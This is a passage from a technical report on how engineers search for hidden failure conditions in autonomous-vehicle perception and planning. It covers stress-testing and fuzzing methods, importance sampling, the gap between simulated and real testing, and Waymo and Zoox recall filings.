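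An older attack on object detectors, which removes the lidar points that matter most to the network, made the system fail in even more scenes (69.1%). But it removed about 200 times as large a share of the points on the affected vehicle, and Delecki and colleagues consider such disturbances unlikely in the real world. In a separate test on one turning car, they found that removing just 15 points in a single frame reversed the detector's estimate of the car's heading.

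These are perception errors and not yet hazardous behaviour, because no vehicle reacted to them. The experiment also stopped at the most likely failure found in each scene and did not sort the failures by type, so the number of distinct weaknesses behind them is unknown.

Warner and colleagues instead tested a real planner with simulated perception errors. Besides the learning agent, they used diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the least safe 30% of its outputs, and retrains the model on them.

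| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The search effort in the table excludes 1,000 training runs for each of the two search methods. Training took 9 hours for one and 13 for the other. Diffusion sampling caused fewer collisions but may be more useful, because the noise in its crashes was about as likely as ordinary random noise (last column). The learning agent nearly always caused a crash, but with far less probable noise. Four of the nine diffusion crashes were physically unavoidable once the noise had taken effect, and the planner was at fault in the other five.

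This search finds a hazardous error sequence in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's sense, which is a series of position errors that makes the truck crash. It doesn't identify a triggering condition, because it doesn't show what on a real road would produce those errors. The noise model also shifts the other vehicle's position but never removes the vehicle, although a learned detector can miss a vehicle entirely.

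### How many of the failures are different?

Many failures may reflect the same weakness. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that search tools built to find individual failures usually cover only a limited portion of the possible ones. In the truck study, 300 collisions from the learning agent fell into three patterns. Warner and colleagues describe the method as prone to "mode collapse", in which all the failures it finds follow much the same pattern.

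*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-Fuzzer, a tool designed to search for variety directly. It changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles around a simulated car driven by Apollo. After each run, it builds a graph linking the other vehicles' positions, the car's actions and whether a collision followed. It favours scenarios whose graphs differ from earlier ones, and it mostly alters the vehicles that had the strongest influence on the car.

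They compared it with random testing and two evolutionary tools in four road situations, with two runs of ten hours in each. These are the averages:

| Method | Violations | Distinct causal patterns | Scenarios before the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 | 79 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32 |

DoppelTest found almost six times as many violations as random testing but did not find a greater number of distinct patterns, so by this measure its extra collisions were repetitions. Causal-Fuzzer found more patterns, about one every 47 minutes, which was roughly twice as many as any of the other methods.

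The comparison somewhat favours Causal-Fuzzer, because Tang and colleagues measured variety with the same kind of graph that the tool uses to guide its search. Two runs per situation is also a small sample. Causal-Fuzzer's early first violation is largely due to one situation, where it needed 7.5 scenarios and the other tools needed about 150. In another situation it needed 69, while AV-Fuzzer needed 27. A violation is also not always the tested car's fault. In the collision Tang and colleagues use to illustrate the method, another vehicle hits the car from behind on the right. Engineers would have to separate out such cases before they could identify a weakness in Apollo.

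### Language models as test designers

The newest approach uses language models to generate the tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes one such system, which a team at the University of York built to run on one laptop. The system tests a simulated robot with seven lidar beams. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

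One language model writes four room layouts at a time, a second critiques them, and the first revises them. Software then checks the format, and the simulator runs each layout 50 times. If the robot does badly, for example by colliding more than 24 times, the system prompts for similar layouts. If it does well, the system prompts for layouts unlike the recent ones.

The York team generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed its task in about 80% of runs with random layouts. It completed the task less often and collided more with the language models' layouts. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of those runs. The language models placed obstacles in circles, walls and T-junctions, which random placement rarely produces.

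It is unclear how much of this success comes from clever design, because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, whereas the random methods drew from a wider range. A fuller room is harder to cross however it is arranged, so a random method that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. The language models also covered the room less evenly, tending to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. The York team therefore recommends using both methods together.

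The team's hazard report lists only two distinct triggering conditions: dense clusters near the start, and blocked tiles that force the robot to reverse. The second was already largely known, since the robot has no lidar at the back and the team had penalised reversing during training for that reason.

### From searched failures to a failure rate

The same truck, running the same software, crashed in 94.6% of the learning agent's runs and in none of the random ones, so the crash rate reflects the search method. When Warner and colleagues raised the learning algorithm's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of collisions in a 300-run trial fell from 96% to 3%. A developer could therefore make the truck look much safer or more dangerous by changing only the search settings.

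Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, provide a second example, which doesn't involve perception. They simulated traffic on Hong Kong streets and let a search algorithm control one vehicle's steering and acceleration. This caused a collision in 85% of search episodes. There were no collisions when the same vehicle followed its normal driving model.

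Importance sampling turns the results of a biased search into an estimate of *P*. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution *q*(*x*) that makes failures more common, then multiply each failure by the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) to correct for this. With *N* runs, the estimate is:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, and a car fails in 10% of rainy runs and never in dry ones. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 ordinary random runs, testers would see one failure on average, with a 37% chance of seeing none.

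Now they make half of the runs rainy. Each rainy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 50 of the 500 rainy runs fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001, the correct value. The raw share of failures is 5%, which is fifty times too high. The typical error of the weighted estimate is about 0.00014. Ordinary random sampling would need about 53,000 runs to reach the same precision.

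In the same example, suppose the car can also fail in dry weather. If a single dry run fails, it adds 1.98/1,000 and triples the estimate, so a rare event with a large weight can dominate the result. The estimate also depends on *p*. If rain really makes up 2% of driving, the true rate is twice as high, and the test results would not show the mistake.

A third problem arises when *q* is zero for something that occurs in reality. Suppose that smoke is present in 0.1% of driving and that the car always fails in it. Smoke then adds 0.001 to the true failure rate, doubling it from 0.001 to 0.002. But if none of the tests contain smoke, the estimate remains 0.001, however many runs the testers add. Corso and colleagues state formally that *q*(*x*) must be greater than zero wherever a failure has a non-zero probability under *p*.

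The ideal sampling distribution, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*)/*P*, draws only failures, in proportion to their real frequency, and would give an estimate with no random error. But computing it requires *P*, the number the testers are trying to find, so practical algorithms approximate it from the failures found so far. If the search has settled on one pattern of failure, the approximation will rarely sample the others, and the estimate will usually be too low.

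Many searches don't allow the correction. For example, an evolutionary algorithm picks scenarios by mutation and selection and does not normally supply a *q*(*x*). The 98.4 violations that Causal-Fuzzer found cannot be converted into a failure rate for Apollo. For the truck, even a correct conversion would give the failure rate only under an assumed noise model. Warner and colleagues chose that model as an upper limit on what a sensor may do and did not measure the noise of a real sensor.

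### Factors that the search space leaves out

Khatun, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, propose varying the parameters of known hazardous scenarios in simulation to identify unknown ones, which would shrink area 3. They offer no experiment, but the searches above support the idea for one kind of unknown, an unlisted arrangement of ordinary factors. In Tang and colleagues' scenarios, those factors are a car ahead, a car behind and a change of speed, and nobody had listed the arrangement of them that leads to a crash.

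The idea fails for unlisted factors. Moss and colleagues' search could find the worst combination of approach angle and distance for the runway detector, but it could not reveal a failure on a wet runway, because the images it requested differed only in angle and distance. More runs don't help, and neither do the usual measures of coverage. Dispersion, for example, is the radius of the largest gap between tests in the search space, and a tester can make it as small as desired even if the space omits a dimension such as runway wetness.

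A search can find failures caused by conditions that were not test parameters, as long as the simulator produces those conditions when the parameters change. In the TaxiNet tests, neither the aircraft's shadow nor the painted strip was a parameter, but the simulator drew both. A detailed simulator can therefore expose problems the testers did not have in mind, even when their list of parameters is short, but it cannot expose a problem with smoke if its developers never modelled smoke.

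Generative models could widen the search space because they draw on far more material than one team's list, but so far they have mostly produced cases within an existing space. The York language models could choose only the positions, angles and sizes of obstacles and the numbers and positions of tiles. The team points out that the same file format could also describe weather, scenery and moving objects. A language model might then suggest a factor that the engineers had forgotten, but someone would still have to build a simulator that reproduces how that factor appears to the sensors. The diffusion model in the truck study generates only position errors for one vehicle.

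Models that learn how people drive offer a different kind of extension, because they can produce manoeuvres that no engineer wrote down. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain that common simulators move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths, and so miss much of the variety of human behaviour. To be useful in tests, learned models must remain realistic when the tested car does something that no recorded driver did, and must stay stable over long runs. The survey does not cover the simulation of camera, lidar and radar data, and better traffic behaviour does not by itself add unusual light, surfaces or objects.

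Wider search spaces also contain more invalid or implausible scenarios. When the York team removed the description of the environment from the prompt, the language model made obstacles larger than the rules allowed. When they removed the description of the robot, it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. To make scenarios more plausible, Li and colleagues rewarded their search for smooth and natural driving as well as for collisions. Before this change, the controlled vehicle used all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres about equally. Afterwards it mostly braked hard, which they consider closer to how real accidents happen. The share of episodes with a collision also rose, from 75.6% to 85%.

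Such filters can discard the unknown conditions that testers are trying to find. A model that learns what is plausible from ordinary traffic would probably reject a scene with a picture of a child painted on the road, although some towns have painted such pictures. A stricter filter leaves testers fewer impossible scenes to check by hand, but it may also remove more of the strange but real ones.

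## Do failures found in simulation occur in the real world?

The shadow that misled TaxiNet, the deer that Apollo never detected and most of the other failures described so far occurred in simulators. A simulator can mislead testers in two ways. It can produce a failure that the real machine would not have, because the simulated sensor data contain something that real sensors would never record. It can also let the simulated machine pass where the real one would fail, because it leaves out whatever causes the failure. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but false confidence is worse in a search for unknown conditions, because testers record a pass and the condition stays in area 3.

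In a review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 132 studies made a direct comparison. Only 34 measured a safety outcome such as collisions, and eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. There is far more evidence on how closely simulated sensor data resemble real data than on whether a car that fails in simulation also fails in the real world.

### Why sensing is harder to simulate than motion

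A car's motion depends on a fairly small number of quantities that engineers can measure, such as mass, tyre grip and steering response. A single camera frame contains millions of pixel values, each of which depends on the light, the materials in the scene, the lens and the electronics.

Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and washes out part of the image. If a simulator draws the sun as a bright disc without the scatter, a pedestrian beside it stays visible in the simulated image. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, so headlights appear twice and lane markings fade. Raindrops reflect some of a lidar pulse straight back, which creates points where there is no solid object, and they weaken the return from a car behind them. Sensor noise also varies with exposure and temperature, so adding the same random noise to every frame doesn't reproduce it.

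Engineers can model such effects one at a time. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 28 did so with physical sensor models, half of them for lidar, but only three used a chamber with artificial rain, fog or spray. Delecki and colleagues also used a physical model for the rain in their lidar search, so the credibility of the failures they found depends on how accurate that model is.

Learned perception adds a further problem because nobody knows which details matter to the network. It may depend on fine texture or noise that people overlook when they judge a rendered street by its shapes and lighting. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images can look alike and still produce different responses inside a network, and that a more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour. Testers therefore have to compare how the system behaves in simulation and in the real world.

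### The same pedestrian on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reports an early comparison, from 2020, with a full-size car running Apollo. The team built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The car broke the safety rule if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which it did in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. The team then repeated seven of the tests on the real track with a pedestrian dummy:

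| Result in simulation | Test cases | Runs on the track | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Both cases that were unsafe in simulation failed at least twice on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. This is good evidence that simulation can direct testers to real failures. The evidence that cases which pass in simulation are safe on the track is weaker, because one failure in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 0.2% and 32%. In that failure, the simulator also greatly overestimated the gap, predicting 5.85 metres when it was 1.94 metres on the track.

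The team replayed the recordings to find the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, one to prediction and one, the collision, to perception, which had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Another run of the same test case failed because of planning. A test case can therefore fail both in simulation and on the track but for different reasons, so testers who want to confirm a triggering condition have to compare causes as well as outcomes.

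Some of the mismatch arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand on the track. To remove this effect, the team reran the simulations with the timings recorded on the track. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator had not modelled a slight uphill slope precisely.

### A small car in four settings

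*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated errors in simulated sensing from errors in simulated motion, which the track study could not do. It used a small indoor car and four kinds of test. The first was pure simulation. In the second, the real car drove on the real floor but received simulated sensor data. The third, mixed reality, inserted virtual obstacles into the real sensor data. The fourth was entirely real.

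They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle, trained on nearly 180,000 real images from one room. The other detected obstacles by grouping depth readings with a conventional algorithm and then planned a path. Neither system failed in an easy layout. The harder tests gave these failure counts:

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
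|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The failure in the first row is a false alarm. Using the real car made no difference, but using real images did, so the rendered images caused it. A developer who relied on the simulator would have tried to fix a problem the car didn't have.

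The second row shows false confidence. The real car's failures came from perception, since it completed all eight runs when the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The simulated depth sensor was too clean to cause these failures. Without the test using true positions, the difference of four failures in eight runs could be chance, which would produce one at least this large about 8% of the time.

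The unfamiliar room is the closest of the three to an unknown triggering condition. It had a cluttered background, a different floor and narrower lane markings. The simulator reproduced the floor and markings, and the network passed every time in simulation. The team suspects that the simulator's static visuals failed to capture the rest of the change.

The simulated motion was inaccurate too. With the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. But when the planner was given the obstacles' true positions, the simulated path differed from the real one by 0.25 metres, compared with 1.37 metres when it relied on perception. The controller corrected much of the motion error as the car drove, but it could not correct for an obstacle that perception had misplaced.

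Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three rows, which makes it a promising compromise. But the inserted obstacle is rendered, so the method would not reveal that a real obstacle's shiny surface confuses the camera. The experiment also took place indoors, without rain or sun.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Developers can also build simulations from recorded drives. Neural rendering learns a three-dimensional scene from a drive's sensor data and generates new views of it. A world model is a network trained to generate the next sensor readings after each action of the car, so it can simulate drives that never took place.

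Both methods can reproduce real light and texture better than hand-built scenes can. But like learned traffic models, they can match a recording closely and still be wrong once the tested car leaves the recorded path. In the 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks of new viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They cite Waymo's world model, which generates data for several sensors at once, as a reason for these checks.

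Training a detector and a world model on the same company's data creates another risk. If the company's fleet has never recorded smoke across a road, both models may have been trained without examples of it. The world model might then generate smoke that looks convincing but matches the detector's learned representation of smoke more closely than it matches real smoke. The survey recommends keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train either model, which would help to expose this problem, but only if the evaluation data contain smoke.

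### Combining a cheap simulator with a costly one

Detailed sensor simulation is slow, so testers may want to reserve it for the scenarios that need it. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that chooses a simulator for each scenario during an evolutionary search. They tested it on Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, a motion planner.

For Autoware Mini, the slower simulator models the physics of the vehicle and generates lidar data that the software has to interpret. The faster one moves the car by a simple geometric model and gives the software the exact position of every obstacle, so it skips perception and cannot show a detection failure. The faster simulator runs 1.8 times as fast as the slower one for Autoware Mini, and four times as fast for FrenetiX.

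The tool works in two stages:

1. It runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts match. A classifier learns to predict a match from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.
2. During the search, it uses the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 0.8, and the costly one otherwise.

When the two simulators' verdicts differ, the method treats the more compute-intensive simulator as correct. In 592 paired scenarios, the verdicts matched 78.5% of the time for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, so nearly all the matches were passes. The paper describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the reverse.

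Sorokin and colleagues ran each search six times and counted only failures that the costly simulator confirmed. These are the averages per search:

| Method | Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | Highway lane change, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Costly simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Costly simulator with a model that predicts scores | 164 | 88 | 37 |
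| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario, with 31% fewer runs of the compute-intensive simulator than when that simulator was used alone. It also found more kinds of failure, covering 94% of the failure groups in the pedestrian scenario, compared with 60% for the compute-intensive simulator. Learning which simulator to use explains only part of the gain. SimFusion found 17% more failures than a random choice of simulator for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX, but random choice also found roughly twice as many as the compute-intensive simulator alone.

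Passes in the faster simulator are less reassuring. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of them in the slower simulator, 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. Missing these failures is acceptable in a tool for finding failures quickly, but it would be a serious error in an argument that the car is safe. The classifier for the pedestrian scenario also receives only two speeds and a distance, so it cannot learn that sensing matters more in fog. All the runs were simulated, so even the confirmed failures have not been shown to occur on a road.

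### Verdicts that change on repetition

Repeating a test in the same simulator can change the verdict, as in the braking check with 24 missed frames. Software engineers call such a test flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined, and excludes them from its dataset. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that a third of the driving scenarios it ran in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

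Identical simulations can give different results because of simulator bugs, image rendering, and parallel programs whose timing varies slightly from run to run. Some of the variation may also come from the driving software itself. In the 2020 track study, the simulator was deterministic, yet five identical simulations produced different paths, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. If a small change in timing decides whether a simulated car stops, the same may happen on the road, and discarding the test as flaky could mean missing a real weakness.

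In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found with two simulators that flaky tests are a particular problem for automated search. If 1,000 scenarios each fail in 2% of runs purely because of timing, running each once produces about 20 failures, but rerunning those 20 will probably produce none. Conversely, a scenario that fails in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of passing five times in a row. Testers therefore need to repeat both passes and failures and report the share of runs that fail.

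Another remedy is to run each test in two simulators and trust the results that match. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) develops this approach, which can filter out failures caused by one simulator's quirks. But both simulators may leave out the same effect, such as reflections on wet roads, and then passing in both is no evidence that the system works on wet roads. If only one simulator models the reflections, the filter could discard a failure that would also occur on a real road.

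### Confirming failures and sampling passes

A simulated failure that recurs when the test is repeated is a reason to investigate a potential triggering condition. It becomes evidence about the real machine once testers stage the condition physically and the same part of the system fails in the same way. Until then, engineers can use it to decide which track tests to run or which real images to collect, but they should be wary of retraining a detector on it, since the rendering may have caused the failure.

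A pass in simulation is evidence only about effects that the simulator models and that someone has compared with reality. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests and combines them with physical checks. A virtual pass with idealised perception can support a claim about braking or steering, but it doesn't show that the car would have detected the obstacle.

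Simulated passes are much harder to check physically than simulated failures because there are so many more of them. In the 2020 study, eight people took a day to set up and complete about 25 track runs. If 1% of 10,000 simulated passes would fail in reality, a random sample of 25 has only a 22% chance of including any of those 100 hidden failures. Testers can improve the odds by choosing cases near the edge of failure or in conditions where the sensor model is weakest, but as with any guided search, this biases the estimated failure rate.

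## What has driving on public roads revealed?

Driving on public roads can reveal conditions that a simulator leaves out because nobody has modelled them, but engineers cannot choose when those conditions occur. If a condition occurs once in 10 million miles, a test fleet that drives 1 million miles has about a 10% chance of meeting it, while a commercial service that drives 100 million miles will meet it about ten times. Engineers therefore discover many rare conditions only after release, when passengers and bystanders are already exposed to them.

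### Looking for surprises in road data

Before release, developers send cars on exploratory drives with a safety driver at the wheel. They choose unfamiliar towns, bad weather and awkward junctions, and examine every moment when the driver took over. A careful driver takes over early, so engineers often have to rerun the situation in a simulator to learn whether the car would have coped.

In silent running, often called shadow mode, a human drives while the software processes the live sensor data and computes what it would have done. Engineers log the cases where the software's decision differs from the driver's. If the human waits behind a stopped school bus and the software would have moved off, the log captures a possible triggering condition without putting anyone in danger. But as with replayed recordings, the software never controls the car, so engineers cannot see what would have followed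 its first wrong decision.

Once a fleet is in service, engineers can search its records for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or conflicting camera and lidar detections. Later frames can also reveal earlier misses. If a pedestrian first appears in the object list at 10 metres, the earlier frames probably contain a pedestrian that the detector missed. This kind of search only finds failures that leave some sign in the records. If every sensor misses an object and the car happens to pass it safely, the records look normal.

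### Testing the data against expectations

Most surprises in driving records have ordinary explanations, and a fleet produces far more footage than people can watch. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) propose a statistical filter in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They model how the known factors should affect perception, look for scenes that are improbable under that model, and ask experts what those scenes have in common.

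The test car had four lidars on its roof and drove mostly on European highways. A neural network detected vehicles in the lidar data, and a separate set of labels gave the vehicles' true positions. A labelled vehicle with no matching detection counted as a miss.

Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In it, weather affects the light and the state of the road, and these affect reflections. The chance of missing a vehicle depends directly on reflections, how much another object hides the vehicle, and whether part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view.

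The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fill in the tables by counting. If *M*(*u*) training examples have the combination of causes *u*, and *M*(*u*, *x*) of those also have the outcome *x*, the estimated probability of *x* is *M*(*u*, *x*)/*M*(*u*).
2. Look up the probability of what happened to each object in the test data. Suppose the network missed 1% of fully visible, unreflective vehicles in training. A miss of such a vehicle in the test data then gets a probability of 0.01.
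3. Work out how unusual that is. The p-value is the share of training examples with an outcome at least as improbable. If the share is 2%, the object falls below the 5% threshold and counts as surprising.
4. Flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects are surprising.
5. Show the flagged scenes to the experts. If they can name a new factor, add it to the diagram and repeat the test. If the factor explains the misses, fewer scenes should now be surprising.

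The filter flagged 3.68% of test scenes on average, which made the experts' task manageable. They examined 62 scenes with surprising misses and suggested a new factor in 33 of them, such as dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions, cars loaded on a trailer, or lanes at different heights. They could not name a factor in the other 29, which the method treats as chance. Eight scenes contained label errors, so some apparent perception failures were mistakes in the reference data.

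Adee and colleagues could retest only the factors for which they had labels:

| Factor added | What it should explain | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Hidden vehicles | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
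| Highway or city | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |

The last result is inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from city streets. The retest was useful because it ruled out a factor that the experts had found plausible in 11 scenes. But the one factor it confirmed was dense traffic, where most engineers would already expect a lidar to miss more vehicles because they hide one another. Cars on a trailer are a better candidate for an unlisted condition, but there were no labels for them.

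The filter is also looser than its 5% threshold suggests, because one clearly surprising object is enough to flag any scene with fewer than 20 objects. It can fail to flag a condition that is common in the training data, because the resulting misses then count as normal in the tables. Adee and colleagues assume that the training data contain no scenes of the rare kind, but they split the data at random, which makes the two parts similar. Fitting the tables to old drives and testing new ones against them would suit a growing fleet better. Adee and colleagues also concede that the diagram may remain incomplete after many rounds.

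### What the recall filings record

Recall filings are the best public record of conditions that all these methods missed. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update to cars that the company owns. The number of vehicles recalled is the number that ran the affected software, not the number that failed.

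The table covers seven recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and Zoox, a smaller robotaxi operator.

| Condition | Date | Vehicles | How it came to light | Where the record places the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle (Waymo) | February 2024 | 444 | Two collisions | Prediction |
| Stopped school bus (Waymo) | December 2025 | 3,067 | Fleet monitoring, a media report | Prediction and planning |
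| Flooded lane on a faster road (Waymo) | May 2026 | 3,791 | One car drove on despite the water | Planning |
| Freeway construction zone (Waymo) | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cars entered | Unclear |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | July 2026 | 105 | One car entered a fire scene | Perception, perhaps also planning |
| Closed freeway lane (Waymo) | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Unclear |
| Officer directing traffic, briefly hidden (Waymo) | November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Unclear |

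Recalls are a selected sample, because when a safety driver or a silent run exposes a condition before release, the developers fix it without filing a recall. The list of recalls therefore gives no information about how many conditions those methods catch.

### Failures of perception

The smoke case matches this topic most closely. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car encountered smoke thick enough to hide an active fire scene, which nobody had closed off with cones. Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and firefighters then set out cones.

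Zoox describes the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, which covers both perception and planning. It first strengthened the measures that keep its cars away from active fires, then on 15 July released new software to improve an "existing capability" to handle smoke. Zoox had therefore already considered smoke, but did not know how the system would behave in smoke this heavy at a scene without cones. This makes smoke a known factor with an unexpected effect. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. It filed the report one day after releasing the update, which was too early to show whether the repair works.

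An earlier Zoox recall involved the clearest perception failure of these cases. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. Zoox considered such a loss highly unlikely at higher speeds. Such a rare case would barely change a detector's average score.

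### Failures of prediction and planning

In Waymo's first case in the table, in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck was driving straight in a turn lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and struck the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

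Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's future motion and does not suggest that the cars failed to detect the pickup. Waymo did not report why the prediction was wrong, but one plausible reason is that vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they point, and the pickup did not. Tow trucks, pickups and turning lanes are all common, so the situation was an unforeseen combination of known factors.

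Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is consistent with the two collisions because both involved the same tow truck on the same day. The collisions also show that cars running the same software share the same weakness. Waymo updated the fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The public record used here contains no later collision of this kind, but because the configuration is so rare, that is weak evidence that the update works.

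School buses are common, and American drivers must generally stop for one that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did slow down or stop, but some then drove on before the bus had retracted the arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. The software includes a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the bus's way and moved it.

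The bus and the feature were both there before the update, so the update turned a situation the cars had handled into a triggering condition.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October through fleet mining, while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted its own investigation. In the incident that started it, according to a later NHTSA letter to Waymo, a car came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

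In the flood case, perception seems to have worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, which suggests the fault was in the decision rather than the sensing. A better depth estimate might also have led to a better decision, though Waymo does not mention one. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. It was still working on a final repair when it filed the report in May, and the report lists only this event.

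### Closed lanes

The construction-zone events are harder to classify. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the fault could lie in planning, perception or both. Waymo does write that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, so perception probably contributed to those events.

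The cause is equally unclear in the officer case. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. The software may have dropped the officer from its object list, as a tracker drops a pedestrian after too many missed frames, or it may have kept the officer on the list but not treated the last instruction as still binding. Waymo completed an update on 6 November 2026.

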